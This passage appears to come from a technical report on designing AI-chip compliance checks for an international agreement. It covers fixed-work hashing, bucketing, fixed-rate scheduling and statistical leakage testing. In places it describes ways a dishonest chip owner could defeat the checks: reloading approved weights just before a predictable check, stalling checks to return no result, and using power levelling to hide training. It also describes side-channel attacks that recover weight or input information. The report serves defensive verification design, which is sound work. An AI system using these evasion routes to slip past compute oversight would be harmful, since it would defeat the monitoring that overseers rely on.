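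The GoFetch website also suggests input blinding, which mixes random values into a calculation so that the attacker cannot control the intermediate results, but this helps only with some cryptographic schemes. Another option is to keep the attacker off the hardware, because the attack needs access to a shared cache. A secure element that runs only approved code already does this.

If the host's operating system controls the timing mode, a hostile host could leave it off while a check runs in an enclave. The attestation would have to show that the mode was on, or the enclave would have to check the setting itself each time it resumed. An auditor would also have to test the exact processor model, since the DIT bit stops the prefetcher on an M3 but not on an M1.

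## Checks that always do the same amount of work

A fixed-work check reads the same amount of memory and takes the same time for every job, so it hides the length of its input, which constant-time code leaves exposed.

### A fixed-work version of the weight-hashing check

The earlier example hashed the weights on an accelerator with 80 GB of memory and compared the fingerprint with ten approved ones. A fixed-work version could go as follows.

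1. The guarantee processor starts the check at a time that does not depend on the job.
2. It reads all 80 GB in a fixed order, including memory that the job is not using.
3. It carries out a hash step for every 64-byte block but keeps the result only if the block belongs to the weights.
4. It compares the fingerprint with all ten on the list and runs every other test in the rule, even after one has failed.
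5. It signs the verdict and holds it until a fixed deadline, such as 10 seconds after the start.

The third step is necessary because the job's intermediate results change constantly, so a hash of the whole memory would never match an approved fingerprint. SHA-256 updates a 32-byte state with each block, and the check can choose between the old and new states with the same mask arithmetic that protects a table lookup. The owner tells the guarantee processor privately where the weights end. A false answer would produce the wrong fingerprint. The owner's software would have to store the weights in one stretch of memory and in an agreed order.

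The check can also hash the list of tensor dimensions mentioned earlier, padded to a fixed length. With 4,096 entries of 50 bytes each, the list takes up about 205 KB, and hashing it adds 20 microseconds.

Running every test adds more time when some tests are slow. In the earlier example, a 0.2-second look at the performance counters is followed by a 3-second analysis only if the job looks suspicious. A fixed-work check always does both. Hashing 80 GB at the assumed 10 GB/s takes another 8 seconds, so the full check takes 11.2 seconds and needs a later deadline.

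Other inputs need their own limits. Padding the log of operations to the size needed for a million accelerators adds about 100 milliseconds to the final check, but padding the copy attached to every message between accelerators would add 28 MB to each message. The check could review a fixed-size random sample of a kernel log, which keeps the work constant but covers a smaller share of the kernels in a busy job.

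A check's start time must not depend on the job, but the owner must not be able to predict it either. If the check ran exactly on the hour, the owner could run a forbidden model for most of the hour, then reload 80 GB of approved weights over PCIe in about 0.6 seconds before the check. The verifier could instead request each check at a random time.

### Why a deadline alone is not enough

The check would do less work if it stopped reading at the end of the weights and held the verdict until the deadline. A distant verifier would see no difference between a 20 GB model and a 60 GB one, but observers nearer the chip would. The table compares the two designs for a check that runs on a secure element, with entries inferred from the attacks described earlier.

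| Observer | What a deadline alone reveals | What fixed work reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Distant verifier | The verdict | The verdict |
| Holder of a power meter | The time at which hashing stops, and so the model's size | Small differences that depend on the data |
| Co-tenant that can detect the check's memory traffic | The length of the copy, and so the model's size | That a check ran |
| Cloud operator that can see which pages the check reads | The number of pages and, if the check hashes tensors separately, their boundaries | The same pages in the same order every time |

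Song and colleagues tested footprint flattening, which keeps the number of pages constant. Fixed work also keeps the duration and speed of the traffic constant.

The remaining differences in power come from the data. If unused memory contains zeros, reading it flips fewer bits than reading weights. SHA-256 also expands each block into a longer series of numbers, and for a block of zeros that whole series is zero. A sensitive probe might therefore detect where the weights end. Filling unused memory with random bytes would make this harder.

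### What the extra reading costs

Reading 80 GB takes 8 seconds, or about 0.2% of an hour. A model with 7 billion weights fills only 14 GB, so the check reads 5.7 times as much as it needs to. But while it runs, the check uses only 0.3% of the H100's 3 TB/s of memory bandwidth. A job that was already using all the bandwidth would lose about 27 milliseconds per check.

If the check reads memory in a fixed order, a dishonest owner can predict which part comes next. Data can arrive over PCIe more than 12 times as fast as the check reads it, so the owner could load each piece of an approved model just in time and keep a forbidden model in the rest of the memory. Blocking all writes to the HBM during the check would prevent this, but few jobs can continue without writing to memory, so most would have to pause, which would increase the check's overhead.

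| Time between checks | Time the job loses if it pauses | Memory bandwidth the check uses if the job continues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.2% | 0.0007% |
| 10 minutes | 1.3% | 0.004% |
| 1 minute | 13% | 0.04% |
| None (continuous checking) | The job cannot run | 0.3% |

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a cost increase of 1–2% would be a significant burden in typical cases, 5% if regulations require the system, and 20% if there is high-level support for it. The cost of an hourly pause is well below all of these figures. Pausing every 10 minutes reaches the 1–2% range, and pausing every minute exceeds 5%.

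Padding adds more computation to a check that recomputes results. Gloria Z describes a scheme in which an auditor picks random samples of a data centre's declared work and has them rerun inside protected virtual machines. Suppose the checker recomputes 100 tokens of a language model's output per second. A 200-token answer takes 2 seconds, but if the longest permitted answer has 4,000 tokens, a fixed-work check takes 40 seconds for every answer.

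Recomputing a fixed number of tokens from a random point in each answer would take much less compute. The checker would still have to process the text before that point, so that text would need padding too. For a mixture-of-experts model, the checker would also have to run every expert or hide which ones it used in some other way.

### When a check misses its deadline

A fixed deadline works only if the check reliably finishes in time. Suppose the check takes 8 seconds on average, with normally distributed noise and a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds. A deadline of 8.5 seconds is five standard deviations above the average, so about one check in 3.5 million misses it. Hourly checks on 100,000 accelerators add up to 2.4 million a day, so one misses the deadline roughly every day and a half. Moving the deadline to 10 seconds makes misses from this noise negligible but does not help with hardware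 faults.

*An Evaluation of Bucketing in Systems with Non-Deterministic Timing Behavior*, by Dantas, Gay and colleagues, discusses two ways to handle late results. A program can release them as soon as they are ready, which gives an observer new durations to learn from, or discard them, which users may not accept. The researchers chose immediate release for their own software. A compliance check could instead send a signed "no result" at the deadline and run again later. If the only possible answers are pass, fail and no result, each check reveals at most log₂ 3 bits (about 1.6).

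Missed deadlines could still reveal what kind of job is running if they happen mostly to certain jobs, such as those that use memory heavily. Hardware that reserved 10 GB/s of memory bandwidth for the check would prevent heavy memory use from causing missed deadlines.

Owners could also abuse the "no result" answer by slowing a check that would otherwise fail. Gloria Z roughly estimates that 1% of the capacity of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, would take about 100 days to reach 10²⁴ operations. This is the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A hundred GPUs that never returned a result would provide that 1%. An agreement would therefore need to limit how many results can be missing before the verifier treats them as a failure.

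### A few permitted durations

A designer can allow only a few durations and round each check up to the next one, instead of padding every check to the maximum. Köpf and Dürmuth proposed this technique, known as bucketing, in 2009 to protect cryptographic code.

For example, the check could read 10, 20, 40 or 80 GB, which takes 1, 2, 4 or 8 seconds. Checking the 14 GB model would then take 2 seconds instead of 8. For any model larger than 5 GB, the check would read at most twice as much as necessary. The timing of a check with *k* duration classes reveals at most log₂ *k* bits, so these four classes reveal at most 2 bits. The unpadded check in the earlier example revealed about 4 bits in a single answer, even with 100 milliseconds of noise.

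Repeating the check reveals nothing new if the job stays in the same class. If the job changes class between checks, each one can reveal up to 2 bits, or up to 48 bits a day if they run hourly.

Noise causes a further leak for jobs near the edge of a class. Suppose the guarantee processor hashes only the weights and then rounds the duration up, with noise of 0.2 seconds. A 38 GB model takes 3.8 seconds on average and misses the 4-second mark in about 16% of checks, while a 36 GB model misses it in about 2%. After 100 checks, an observer could usually tell the two apart. To avoid this, the owner could declare the class in advance. The check would then read exactly 40 GB for either model and answer at a deadline that leaves a margin for noise.

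Timing is also imprecise when software releases the answer. Dantas and colleagues built two versions of bucketing for Java programs, one inside the application and one in the Linux kernel. Both released results at varying times shortly after the boundary, and the exact moment still revealed some information. The two versions reduced the estimated capacity of the timing channel by 84% and 78%. A guarantee processor that ran only the check could probably do better, since Java adds irregular delays, such as pauses to free unused memory.

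### Repeated checks and chosen questions

For cryptographic keys, a stronger limit applies over many measurements. Dantas and colleagues give the maximum leak from *n* timings with *k* possible durations as

log₂ *C*(*n* + *k* − 1, *n*)

Here *C*(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. In the paper's example, a program's running time depends on how many bits of its 512-bit key are ones. By the formula, 153 timings of the unprotected program could reveal the entire key, while the same number of timings with three duration classes would reveal at most 14 bits.

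The formula fails if the observer can choose inputs that affect the running time. Terauchi and Antonopoulos (2019), in *A Formal Analysis of Timing Channel Security via Bucketing*, give a counterexample with only two possible running times. Each request names one position in the secret, and the running time shows whether the bit there is 0 or 1, so an observer can read an *n*-bit secret with *n* requests. Cryptographers can prevent this with input blinding. Köpf and Smith (2010), in *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks*, proved that blinding and bucketing together preserve a standard form of security for public-key encryption.

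A compliance check could have the same weakness if the verifier chose which 1 GB block of weights to test and mismatched blocks took longer to check. With twenty requests, the verifier would learn which blocks of a 20 GB model the owner had retrained, even if the signed verdict covered only the whole model. The weight-hashing check avoids this problem because the verifier supplies only a random number for the signature, and that number does not affect how the check reads memory.

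Terauchi and Antonopoulos also prove a guarantee for systems whose timing does not depend on the observer's input and whose ordinary output is secure. If the possible secrets fall into *k* classes, and timing cannot distinguish secrets within a class, the chance that an attacker recovers the whole secret is less than 1 − 1/*k* + *ε*, where *ε* is the chance of success from the ordinary output alone. The bound holds because at least one class contains 1/*k* or more of the possible secrets. This guarantee is weak for a treaty, since with four classes it ensures only that the attacker fails about a quarter of the time.

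Which part of a program the designer pads can affect how much its timing reveals. In one example, a program runs a loop whose length depends on the secret and then a loop whose length depends on the observer's input. If the designer rounds up the total time, an observer can vary the input and find the secret by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Rounding up only the first loop's time prevents this. A compliance check should therefore finish its padded reading of the weights before it processes anything the verifier has chosen.

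### Predicting the duration

Fixed classes require the designer to know the likely durations in advance. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) uses a separate component to delay a program's outputs. The component can keep the leak below any chosen limit, but a stricter limit makes the system slower. *Predictive mitigation of timing channels in interactive systems* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers, 2011) extends the method to systems that answer requests from several clients. Its component predicts durations from past behaviour, and may also use any public information, then holds the system to those predictions. For a compliance check, this information could include the type of chip and the size class the owner declared.

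A simple version for a compliance check could start with a predicted duration of 1 second. Whenever a check needed longer, the prediction would double, up to 8 seconds, and it would never go down. A large job would double it three times, and every check after that would take 8 seconds.

Checks leak far less if their duration can never fall. Hourly checks over 30 days give 720 answers. With four duration classes and a job that changes freely, those answers could reveal up to 1,440 bits. Under the rule that the duration can never fall, there are *C*(723, 720), or about 63 million, possible histories, so the answers reveal at most 26 bits. The limit for cryptographic keys uses the same expression, but here it counts the ways four durations can follow each other without decreasing. The disadvantage is that one large job permanently slows the checks on that chip. An owner could ask for a reset,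 but each reset would allow up to 26 more bits to leak in the following month.

### Hiding each step by working at a fixed rate

A deadline hides a check's total duration, but the host may still see the steps within it. In *Telekine*, Hunt, Jia and colleagues (2020) ran ResNet50, an image-recognition network, on an AMD GPU and recorded when each step, or kernel, finished. A classifier trained on these timings could often tell what kind of object an image showed, even though the images were encrypted while on the host.

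| Possible kinds of image | Attack accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 50% |
| 3 | 55% | 33% |
| 4 | 42% | 25% |

With 30 kinds of image, the attack was still more than 1.9 times as accurate as guessing. Hunt and colleagues think some GPU operations, probably multiplications by zero, take less time than others. In preliminary tests, the attack was much weaker on NVIDIA GPUs. The total running time revealed little about the image.

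Their defence, Telekine, moves the application and its GPU libraries to the customer's own computer. It sends commands to the GPU in encrypted messages of fixed size at fixed intervals. In the machine-learning tests, Telekine sent 512 kernel launches every 15 milliseconds and copied 1 MB in each direction every 30 milliseconds. When the application had nothing to send, Telekine sent empty launches and dummy data. The host could not observe when kernels started or finished, and the customer's computer copied back the results buffer at fixed intervals until the answer appeared in it.

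Most of the slowdown came from controlling the GPU over a network. The table shows how much longer training took than on a machine with its own GPU, after Hunt and colleagues added each part of the system.

| Model | Remote control | With encryption | With fixed-rate commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 10% | 15% | 19% |
| InceptionV3 | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| DenseNet | 13% | 16% | 22% |

The fixed rate itself added 3 to 6 percentage points. Short tasks slowed down far more. Classifying a single image with ResNet50 took 273 milliseconds instead of 20, because every step had to wait for its scheduled slot and for the network. In a test with an adjustable GPU program, the slowdown was nearly eightfold for 0.14 seconds of computation and 22% for 4.4 seconds. These figures come from a prototype without a protected GPU, so Hunt and colleagues approximated the overhead of decrypting launch commands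 by decrypting them on the host.

A compliance check could use the same method when the host can see its requests, as it might through the H100's partly unencrypted request queue. The check could request 1 MB every 100 microseconds until it had made 80,000 requests. This schedule should slow an 8-second check only slightly, especially if the check uses no long-distance network.

Telekine leaves users to hide a job's total running time themselves. That suits image recognition, where the total reveals little, but it is the main leak in a compliance check, so the check's schedule must always run to its end. Telekine's threat model also excludes attackers with physical sensors. Its schedules for machine learning and graph algorithms differ enough to reveal which kind of program is running, so a compliance check would need the same schedule for every type of job.

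### Keeping the power draw level

Sensors on the power supply could still show when a check starts and stops. The guarantee processor could hide this by hashing continuously and using only some of the passes as real checks. If it drew 3 W, as assumed earlier, it would use about 26 kWh a year per accelerator, and 100,000 accelerators would need 300 kW. The dummy passes should read realistic data, because hashing zeros would draw less power. Continuous hashing would also make it harder for a dishonest owner to tell when a check was under way, as with the always-on encryption hardware discussed earlier.

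Levelling power draw uses a lot of energy if the check runs on the accelerator's compute units, because dummy work would have to match the check's draw of perhaps several hundred watts. Levelling might also conflict with the agreement itself. Detectors that recognise training from power readings depend on the variation that dummy work would hide, so an owner allowed to level power could use that permission to hide training.

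### Checks that use time as evidence

Some checks need to measure time because a slow answer is the sign of cheating. One example is Gloria Z's memory-residency challenge, described earlier, which tests whether data is already in the accelerator's HBM. The table shows how long it takes to read 1 GB from three places, using the H100 bandwidths given earlier.

| Location of the data | Bandwidth | Time to read 1 GB |
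|---|---|---|
| The accelerator's own HBM | 3 TB/s | 0.33 ms |
| Another accelerator, over NVLink | 900 GB/s | 1.1 ms |
| The host, over PCIe | 128 GB/s | 7.8 ms |

A fixed deadline suits this kind of check. An honest chip can finish in 0.33 milliseconds and hold its answer until the deadline, so the verifier learns from the timing only that the answer was on time. Waiting does not help a dishonest owner, who needs to answer sooner. The challenge should always cover the same amount of data, because a challenge on all the weights would take longer for a larger model.

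A longer deadline allows more cheating, because every extra millisecond lets the owner fetch another 128 MB from the host. With a deadline of 4 milliseconds, the owner could keep half of the 1 GB on the host and still answer in time. With a deadline of 0.5 milliseconds, about 6% could come from the host, but an honest chip would have only 0.17 milliseconds to spare and would probably have to pause its job. The owner could also fetch data from a neighbouring accelerator over NVLink, so the verifier would have to challenge all the connected chips at once.

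The slow hashing in the running example can't show whether the data is in the HBM. At 10 GB/s, the check takes 8 seconds whether the data is there or arrives over PCIe, because both links are faster than the check. For the timing to reveal the difference, the accelerator's compute units would have to carry out the challenge at close to full memory speed. A verifier in another country would also struggle to measure a gap of a few milliseconds, so the guarantee processor would need to time the answer with its own clock and report only a pass or a fail. This is one reason accurate timekeeping, which Petrie and Aarne list as a design goal, matters even for a check that hides its own duration.

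Location checks are harder to combine with a fixed response time. In the earlier example with a 2-millisecond limit, suppose every chip waits 0.5 milliseconds before it answers the landmark. A signal takes 0.33 milliseconds to reach a chip 50 km away and return, so the chip's answer arrives after 0.83 milliseconds. For a chip 200 km away, the answer arrives after 1.83 milliseconds. The landmark can still calculate each chip's distance by subtracting the known wait.

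The time at which the answer arrives has to be constant, as with the delay that Petrie and colleagues suggest. The first chip would have to wait 1.67 milliseconds and the second 0.67 milliseconds for both answers to arrive at the 2-millisecond limit. The guarantee processor cannot choose these waits without knowing where it is, but the owner can set them, since extra delay does not help anyone cheat. The owner would aim slightly below the limit to allow for jitter, and would need a separate setting for each landmark. The chip would also have to answer the landmark on schedule even in the middle of an 8-second hash. Otherwise its replies would arrive later during a check and reveal to the landmark when the check was running.

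## Testing whether a check leaks

A fixed-work check should behave identically whatever job the chip is running, and a tester can measure how closely it does. Using one accelerator, the tester runs the check many times during each of two jobs that differ in a single secret, and records everything an observer could measure. If the two sets of readings are distinguishable, the check leaks that secret. Engineers routinely test cryptographic devices this way, but no one appears to have published results for a compliance check.

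### Choosing the two jobs

Each secret needs its own pair of jobs, matched in everything else that could affect the readings.

| Secret under test | First job | Second job | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | Serving with 14 GB of weights | Serving with 70 GB of weights | Type of job |
| Training or serving | Training with 15 GB of weights and four numbers per weight | Serving with 60 GB of weights | Memory in use |
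| Architecture | A few large tensors | Many small tensors | Total size of the weights |
| Which approved model | First on the list | Tenth on the list | Size and architecture |

The two jobs in a pair must both pass the check or both fail it, because otherwise the verdict would distinguish them. To test failures, the tester can compare, for example, an approved model with its third block altered and the same model with its nineteenth block altered.

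The tester should switch between the jobs in random order. If all the small-model runs came first, gradual warming of the equipment could look like a difference between the models. *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation* (Goodwill, Jun and colleagues, 2015) recommends interleaving the two sets of measurements for this reason.

Power readings need an extra comparison because different jobs draw different amounts of power. The tester can record each job's power draw with and without the check, then see whether the check makes the two jobs easier to tell apart. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier already separated training from other work with 97% accuracy, so a check that left accuracy at 97% would have added nothing this classifier could use.

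Page accesses are simpler to test, because a single difference between two logs is enough to fail a fixed-work check.

### The t-test

Duration and power vary from run to run, so the tester needs a way to separate a real difference from chance. Goodwill and colleagues use Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by the difference that chance alone would typically produce:

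*t* = (*x̄*₁ − *x̄*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

Here *x̄* is the average reading for each job, *s* is its standard deviation and *n* is the number of runs. By custom, a value above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak. *Beyond TVLA* (Mikulec, Breier and Hou, 2026) reports that chance produces a value that extreme about 7 times in a million when the samples are large.

Suppose the check takes 10 ms longer for one job than for the other, and each job's durations have a standard deviation of 100 ms.

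| Checks on each job | Difference between averages | Typical difference by chance | *t* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 ms | 4.5 ms | 2.2 | No leak detected |
| 5,000 | 10 ms | 2.0 ms | 5.0 | Leak |

The check is equally leaky in both rows. The first test simply has too little data to show it.

A power trace contains many readings, so the tester calculates *t* separately at every instant. An 8-second check sampled 38,000 times a second gives 304,000 readings. If each has a 7 in a million chance of a false alarm, about two would cross the threshold by chance. Goodwill and colleagues therefore collect two independent sets of traces and fail a device only if *t* crosses the threshold at the same instant and in the same direction in both.

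The method was tried on three devices running AES. A smart card without protection reached a *t* of 74.9 and failed after four minutes of data collection. An unprotected programmable chip failed within an hour. The third device used masking, which combines secret values with random numbers during the calculation, and it passed with a highest *t* of 3.94 after three hours and 216,000 traces. The test that compares fixed inputs with random ones was skipped for that device because it did not allow an operation to be repeated with the same key and data.

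### Timing software with dudect

*Dude, is my code constant time?* (Reparaz, Balasch and Verbauwhede, 2016) applied the same idea to software. Its tool, dudect, runs a function on two kinds of input, times each run and applies a t-test. It needs no model of the processor because it measures the code on the machine that will run it.

In the dudect documentation's sample results, comparing passwords with C's standard `memcmp` function, which can stop at the first difference, produced a *t* of 1,271 after 370,000 runs. A constant-time comparison still had a *t* below 3 after 70 million runs. An encryption routine with a deliberate leak showed no sign of it after 10,000 runs, with a *t* of 0.36, but the leak was clear after about 20,000.

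These tests are quick because each function takes microseconds or less, whereas running an 8-second compliance check 370,000 times would take 34 days. A tester could instead use dudect on the check's short routines, such as the fingerprint comparison and the signature, and save the slower test for the whole check.

Timing tests also miss some leaks. CROCS, a security research group at Masaryk University, notes that dudect cannot distinguish two paths through a program that take exactly the same time. A cloud operator who can see page faults might still tell them apart. *Exploring Micro-architectural Side-Channel Leakages through Statistical Testing* extends dudect to the processor's event counters and finds them more powerful than timing alone.

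### How many runs are enough

Whitnall and Oswald, in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, show how to choose the number of runs before testing starts. The tester first decides on the smallest leak worth finding and expresses it as *d*, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. For two groups of equal size and variance, the total number of measurements is

*N* = 4(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*²

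*z*₁ is the threshold for declaring a leak, and *z*₂ sets the chance of finding a real one. A *z*₂ of 1.64 gives a 95% chance.

In the 10 ms example, *d* is 0.1. With a threshold of 4.5, the tester needs about 15,100 checks, half on each job, which takes 34 hours at 8 seconds per check. If the leak is only 1 ms, the tester needs 1.5 million checks, which takes 140 days on one chip.

An observer needs far less data to exploit the leak than a tester needs to find it. By the earlier averaging calculation, 1,600 checks are enough for the observer to distinguish two jobs that differ by 10 ms. The observer already knows both expected durations and accepts a 2% error rate, whereas the tester has to estimate both averages and keep false alarms to a few in a million. Whitnall and Oswald warn against using the number of traces in a detection test to estimate how many an attacker would need.

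The tester should therefore collect many more measurements than an observer could. Hourly checks on 1,000 accelerators produce 8.8 million answers a year, and one test chip would need more than two years to produce that many. Goodwill and colleagues allow a tester to collect fewer traces if the device itself limits how many an attacker can obtain. Capping the number of checks across the whole cluster would therefore make the test more manageable and slow an observer.

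### Why a pass does not show that a check is safe

The t-test compares only averages. Suppose a check always takes exactly 8 seconds for one job, but for another it takes 7.9 seconds half the time and 8.1 seconds the other half. The averages are equal, so *t* stays near zero however many checks the tester runs, yet an observer could identify the job by timing a single check.

Mikulec and colleagues propose the Anderson–Darling test, which compares whole distributions. They tried it and the t-test on a small neural network running on an embedded device that shuffled the order of its calculations to hide its weights. The Anderson–Darling test detected leaks that the t-test missed. By analysing the power readings at two of these leaks, the researchers recovered the exponent byte of one weight, which gives the weight's approximate magnitude.

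Small leaks also take many traces to detect. Whitnall and Oswald attacked AES on three ordinary devices and found usable leaks with *d* as small as 0.04. Detecting one of these takes about 32,500 traces if the tester accepts a 5% risk each of a false positive and a false negative. Whitnall and Oswald also cite successful attacks on masked hardware that used up to 500 million traces. Detecting leaks of that kind, with *d* around 0.001, would take about 52 million.

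The 2016 edition of ISO/IEC 17825, the international standard for these tests, required 10,000 traces at its third security level and 100,000 at its fourth. It was also prone to failing devices that don't leak. It allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm at each reading, and Whitnall and Oswald calculated that a leak-free device with a 600-reading trace would fail more often than not, even with the repeat test on a second set of data. The compliance check's 304,000-reading trace would produce about 380 false alarms that appeared in both sets.

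Saarinen explains that hardware security modules generally need to meet FIPS 140-3, the main US and Canadian standard, whose two highest levels are expected to use ISO/IEC 17825. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2024), updates the test methods but states that they can reach only low to medium assurance, because the tester treats the device as a closed box. An attacker with more resources than the tester may still break a device that passed, and a state would have more resources than most testing laboratories.

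A more basic limitation for compliance checks is that the standard considers only leakage during cryptographic operations that use keys. This covers signing the verdict but not hashing the weights or adding up the operation log, since neither uses a key. The standard therefore leaves the same gap as the flexHEG specification. ISO/IEC does call for a separate evaluation of each application, covering threats such as traffic analysis, and the two-job test would belong in that evaluation.

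### Tests that train a classifier

A tester can also train a neural network to tell the two jobs apart. Mikulec and colleagues describe one such method, deep learning leakage assessment by Moos and others, in which the network learns from labelled traces and then sorts traces it has not seen. If it does better than guessing, the traces contain information about the job.

Suppose the network sorts 1,000 new traces, half from each job, and gets 580 right. Guessing would get about 500 right, with a standard deviation of 16, so 580 is about five standard deviations above chance. If the network makes both kinds of mistake equally often, its guess gives an observer only about 0.02 bits per check, but the observer could combine guesses from many checks.

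Classifiers can find leaks spread over several moments in a trace, whereas the basic t-test examines one moment at a time. They also tolerate traces that are not lined up exactly. However, the tester needs separate data for training and validation, and a poor result may only mean that the network was badly designed. Song and colleagues' attacker did no better than chance when the victim padded its memory accesses to 256 MiB. This is good evidence that the padding protects against that attacker, but a better one might still succeed.

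### Proving that code is constant-time

A test covers only the jobs that the tester tried, but a proof can cover every possible input. ct-verif, which Reparaz lists among the existing tools for constant-time code, uses formal methods to look for such a proof. The programmer marks each input as public or secret, and the tool tries to prove that any two runs with the same public inputs take the same branches and access the same memory addresses, even if their secret inputs differ.

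The proof depends on which inputs the programmer marks as secret. *Constant Time Analysis*, a guide to a tool that searches code for timing leaks, treats a division involving the data's length as a false positive because it reveals "Length, not content". Under that convention, a weight-hashing loop that stops at the last weight would pass. If the programmer marked the number of weights as secret, ct-verif would have to reject that loop and could accept only one that always ran to the full 80 GB.

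Proof tools also rely on assumptions about the hardware. Ledger Donjon (2024), the security team at a cryptocurrency wallet maker, describes the tool Binsec as sound provided that each instruction takes the same time whatever values it processes. Division breaks this assumption on many processors. A proof about branches and addresses also does not cover power draw, transient execution or prefetchers such as the one the GoFetch attack exploits.

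ct-verif analyses an intermediate version of the program that the compiler later turns into machine code, so the last stage of compilation could still introduce a leak. Binsec analyses the machine code itself.

Few developers use such tools routinely. *"They're not that hard to mitigate"* (Jancar, Fourné and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 44 developers of 27 cryptographic libraries. The developers knew about timing attacks and their consequences but often gave other work priority, because they expected protecting their code to take a great deal of effort. One practical obstacle, according to Ledger Donjon, is that someone has to write and maintain a separate program to set up the inputs for each function under test.

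These obstacles should matter less for a treaty, since a compliance check is one program and governments could pay for the analysis. Trail of Bits' *Constant Time Testing* suggests a sequence that would suit such a check. Developers start with dudect and use a tool called Timecop to locate any leak that dudect finds. They then formally verify the most important code and rerun dudect whenever the code changes.

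### What both sides would need to trust the result

The workload owner wants to protect the model, while the verifier needs to protect the signing key from attacks like TPM-Fail. Either side might hide a leak it found in order to exploit it, so each would need to run its own tests, using job pairs and thresholds that both had agreed on in advance.

Certification by a third party is a weak substitute, as the certified Infineon chips broken by EUCLEAK showed.

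Testers find more when they know how a device works. The dudect documentation advises designing test inputs around the details of the code, and Goodwill and colleagues require the vendor to document its countermeasures and supply a device that testers can control. NVIDIA's Confidential Computing is hard to test this way. Most of the relevant components are closed and NVIDIA's public documents leave many details undefined, so Gu and colleagues had to intercept the security processors' communications to infer what the processors do.

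Open hardware designs are an alternative. OpenTitan is an open-source secure element developed by the non-profit company lowRISC with Google and other partners. Its documentation describes masking in the AES unit, the kind of protection used by the device that passed Goodwill and colleagues' test. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA jointly specified Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that proves the device's identity and measures its firmware. Its documentation describes blinding that randomises the nonce's representation for each ECDSA signature.

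These protections cover keys, so if a guarantee processor used either design, its designers would still have to make the program that reads the weights do a fixed amount of work, and test that program separately.

An open design is also of little use for judging a particular chip unless the chip matches it. The two sides could each pick chips at random from those delivered, test them and take some apart to compare with the published design. If 1% of the chips differed from the design, a random sample of 300 would include at least one that differed 95% of the time. The inspectors might not recognise it, especially if the change were small. Opened chips could not go back into service.

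The parties would have to repeat the tests after every firmware update, because a change to the code or compiler can introduce a leak. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors might have to install an update every three months. Testing ten pairs of jobs for the 10 ms leak would take two weeks on one chip, or a day and a half on ten.

Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to accept an update only if enough of the agreed parties have approved it. Each state could withhold its approval until it had finished its own tests. This would delay urgent repairs, and every chip would keep running firmware with a known flaw until the update was approved. The parties could allow an emergency update after a short test of the routines it changes and require the full test within a fixed number of days, though observers could exploit any leak the repair introduced in the meantime.
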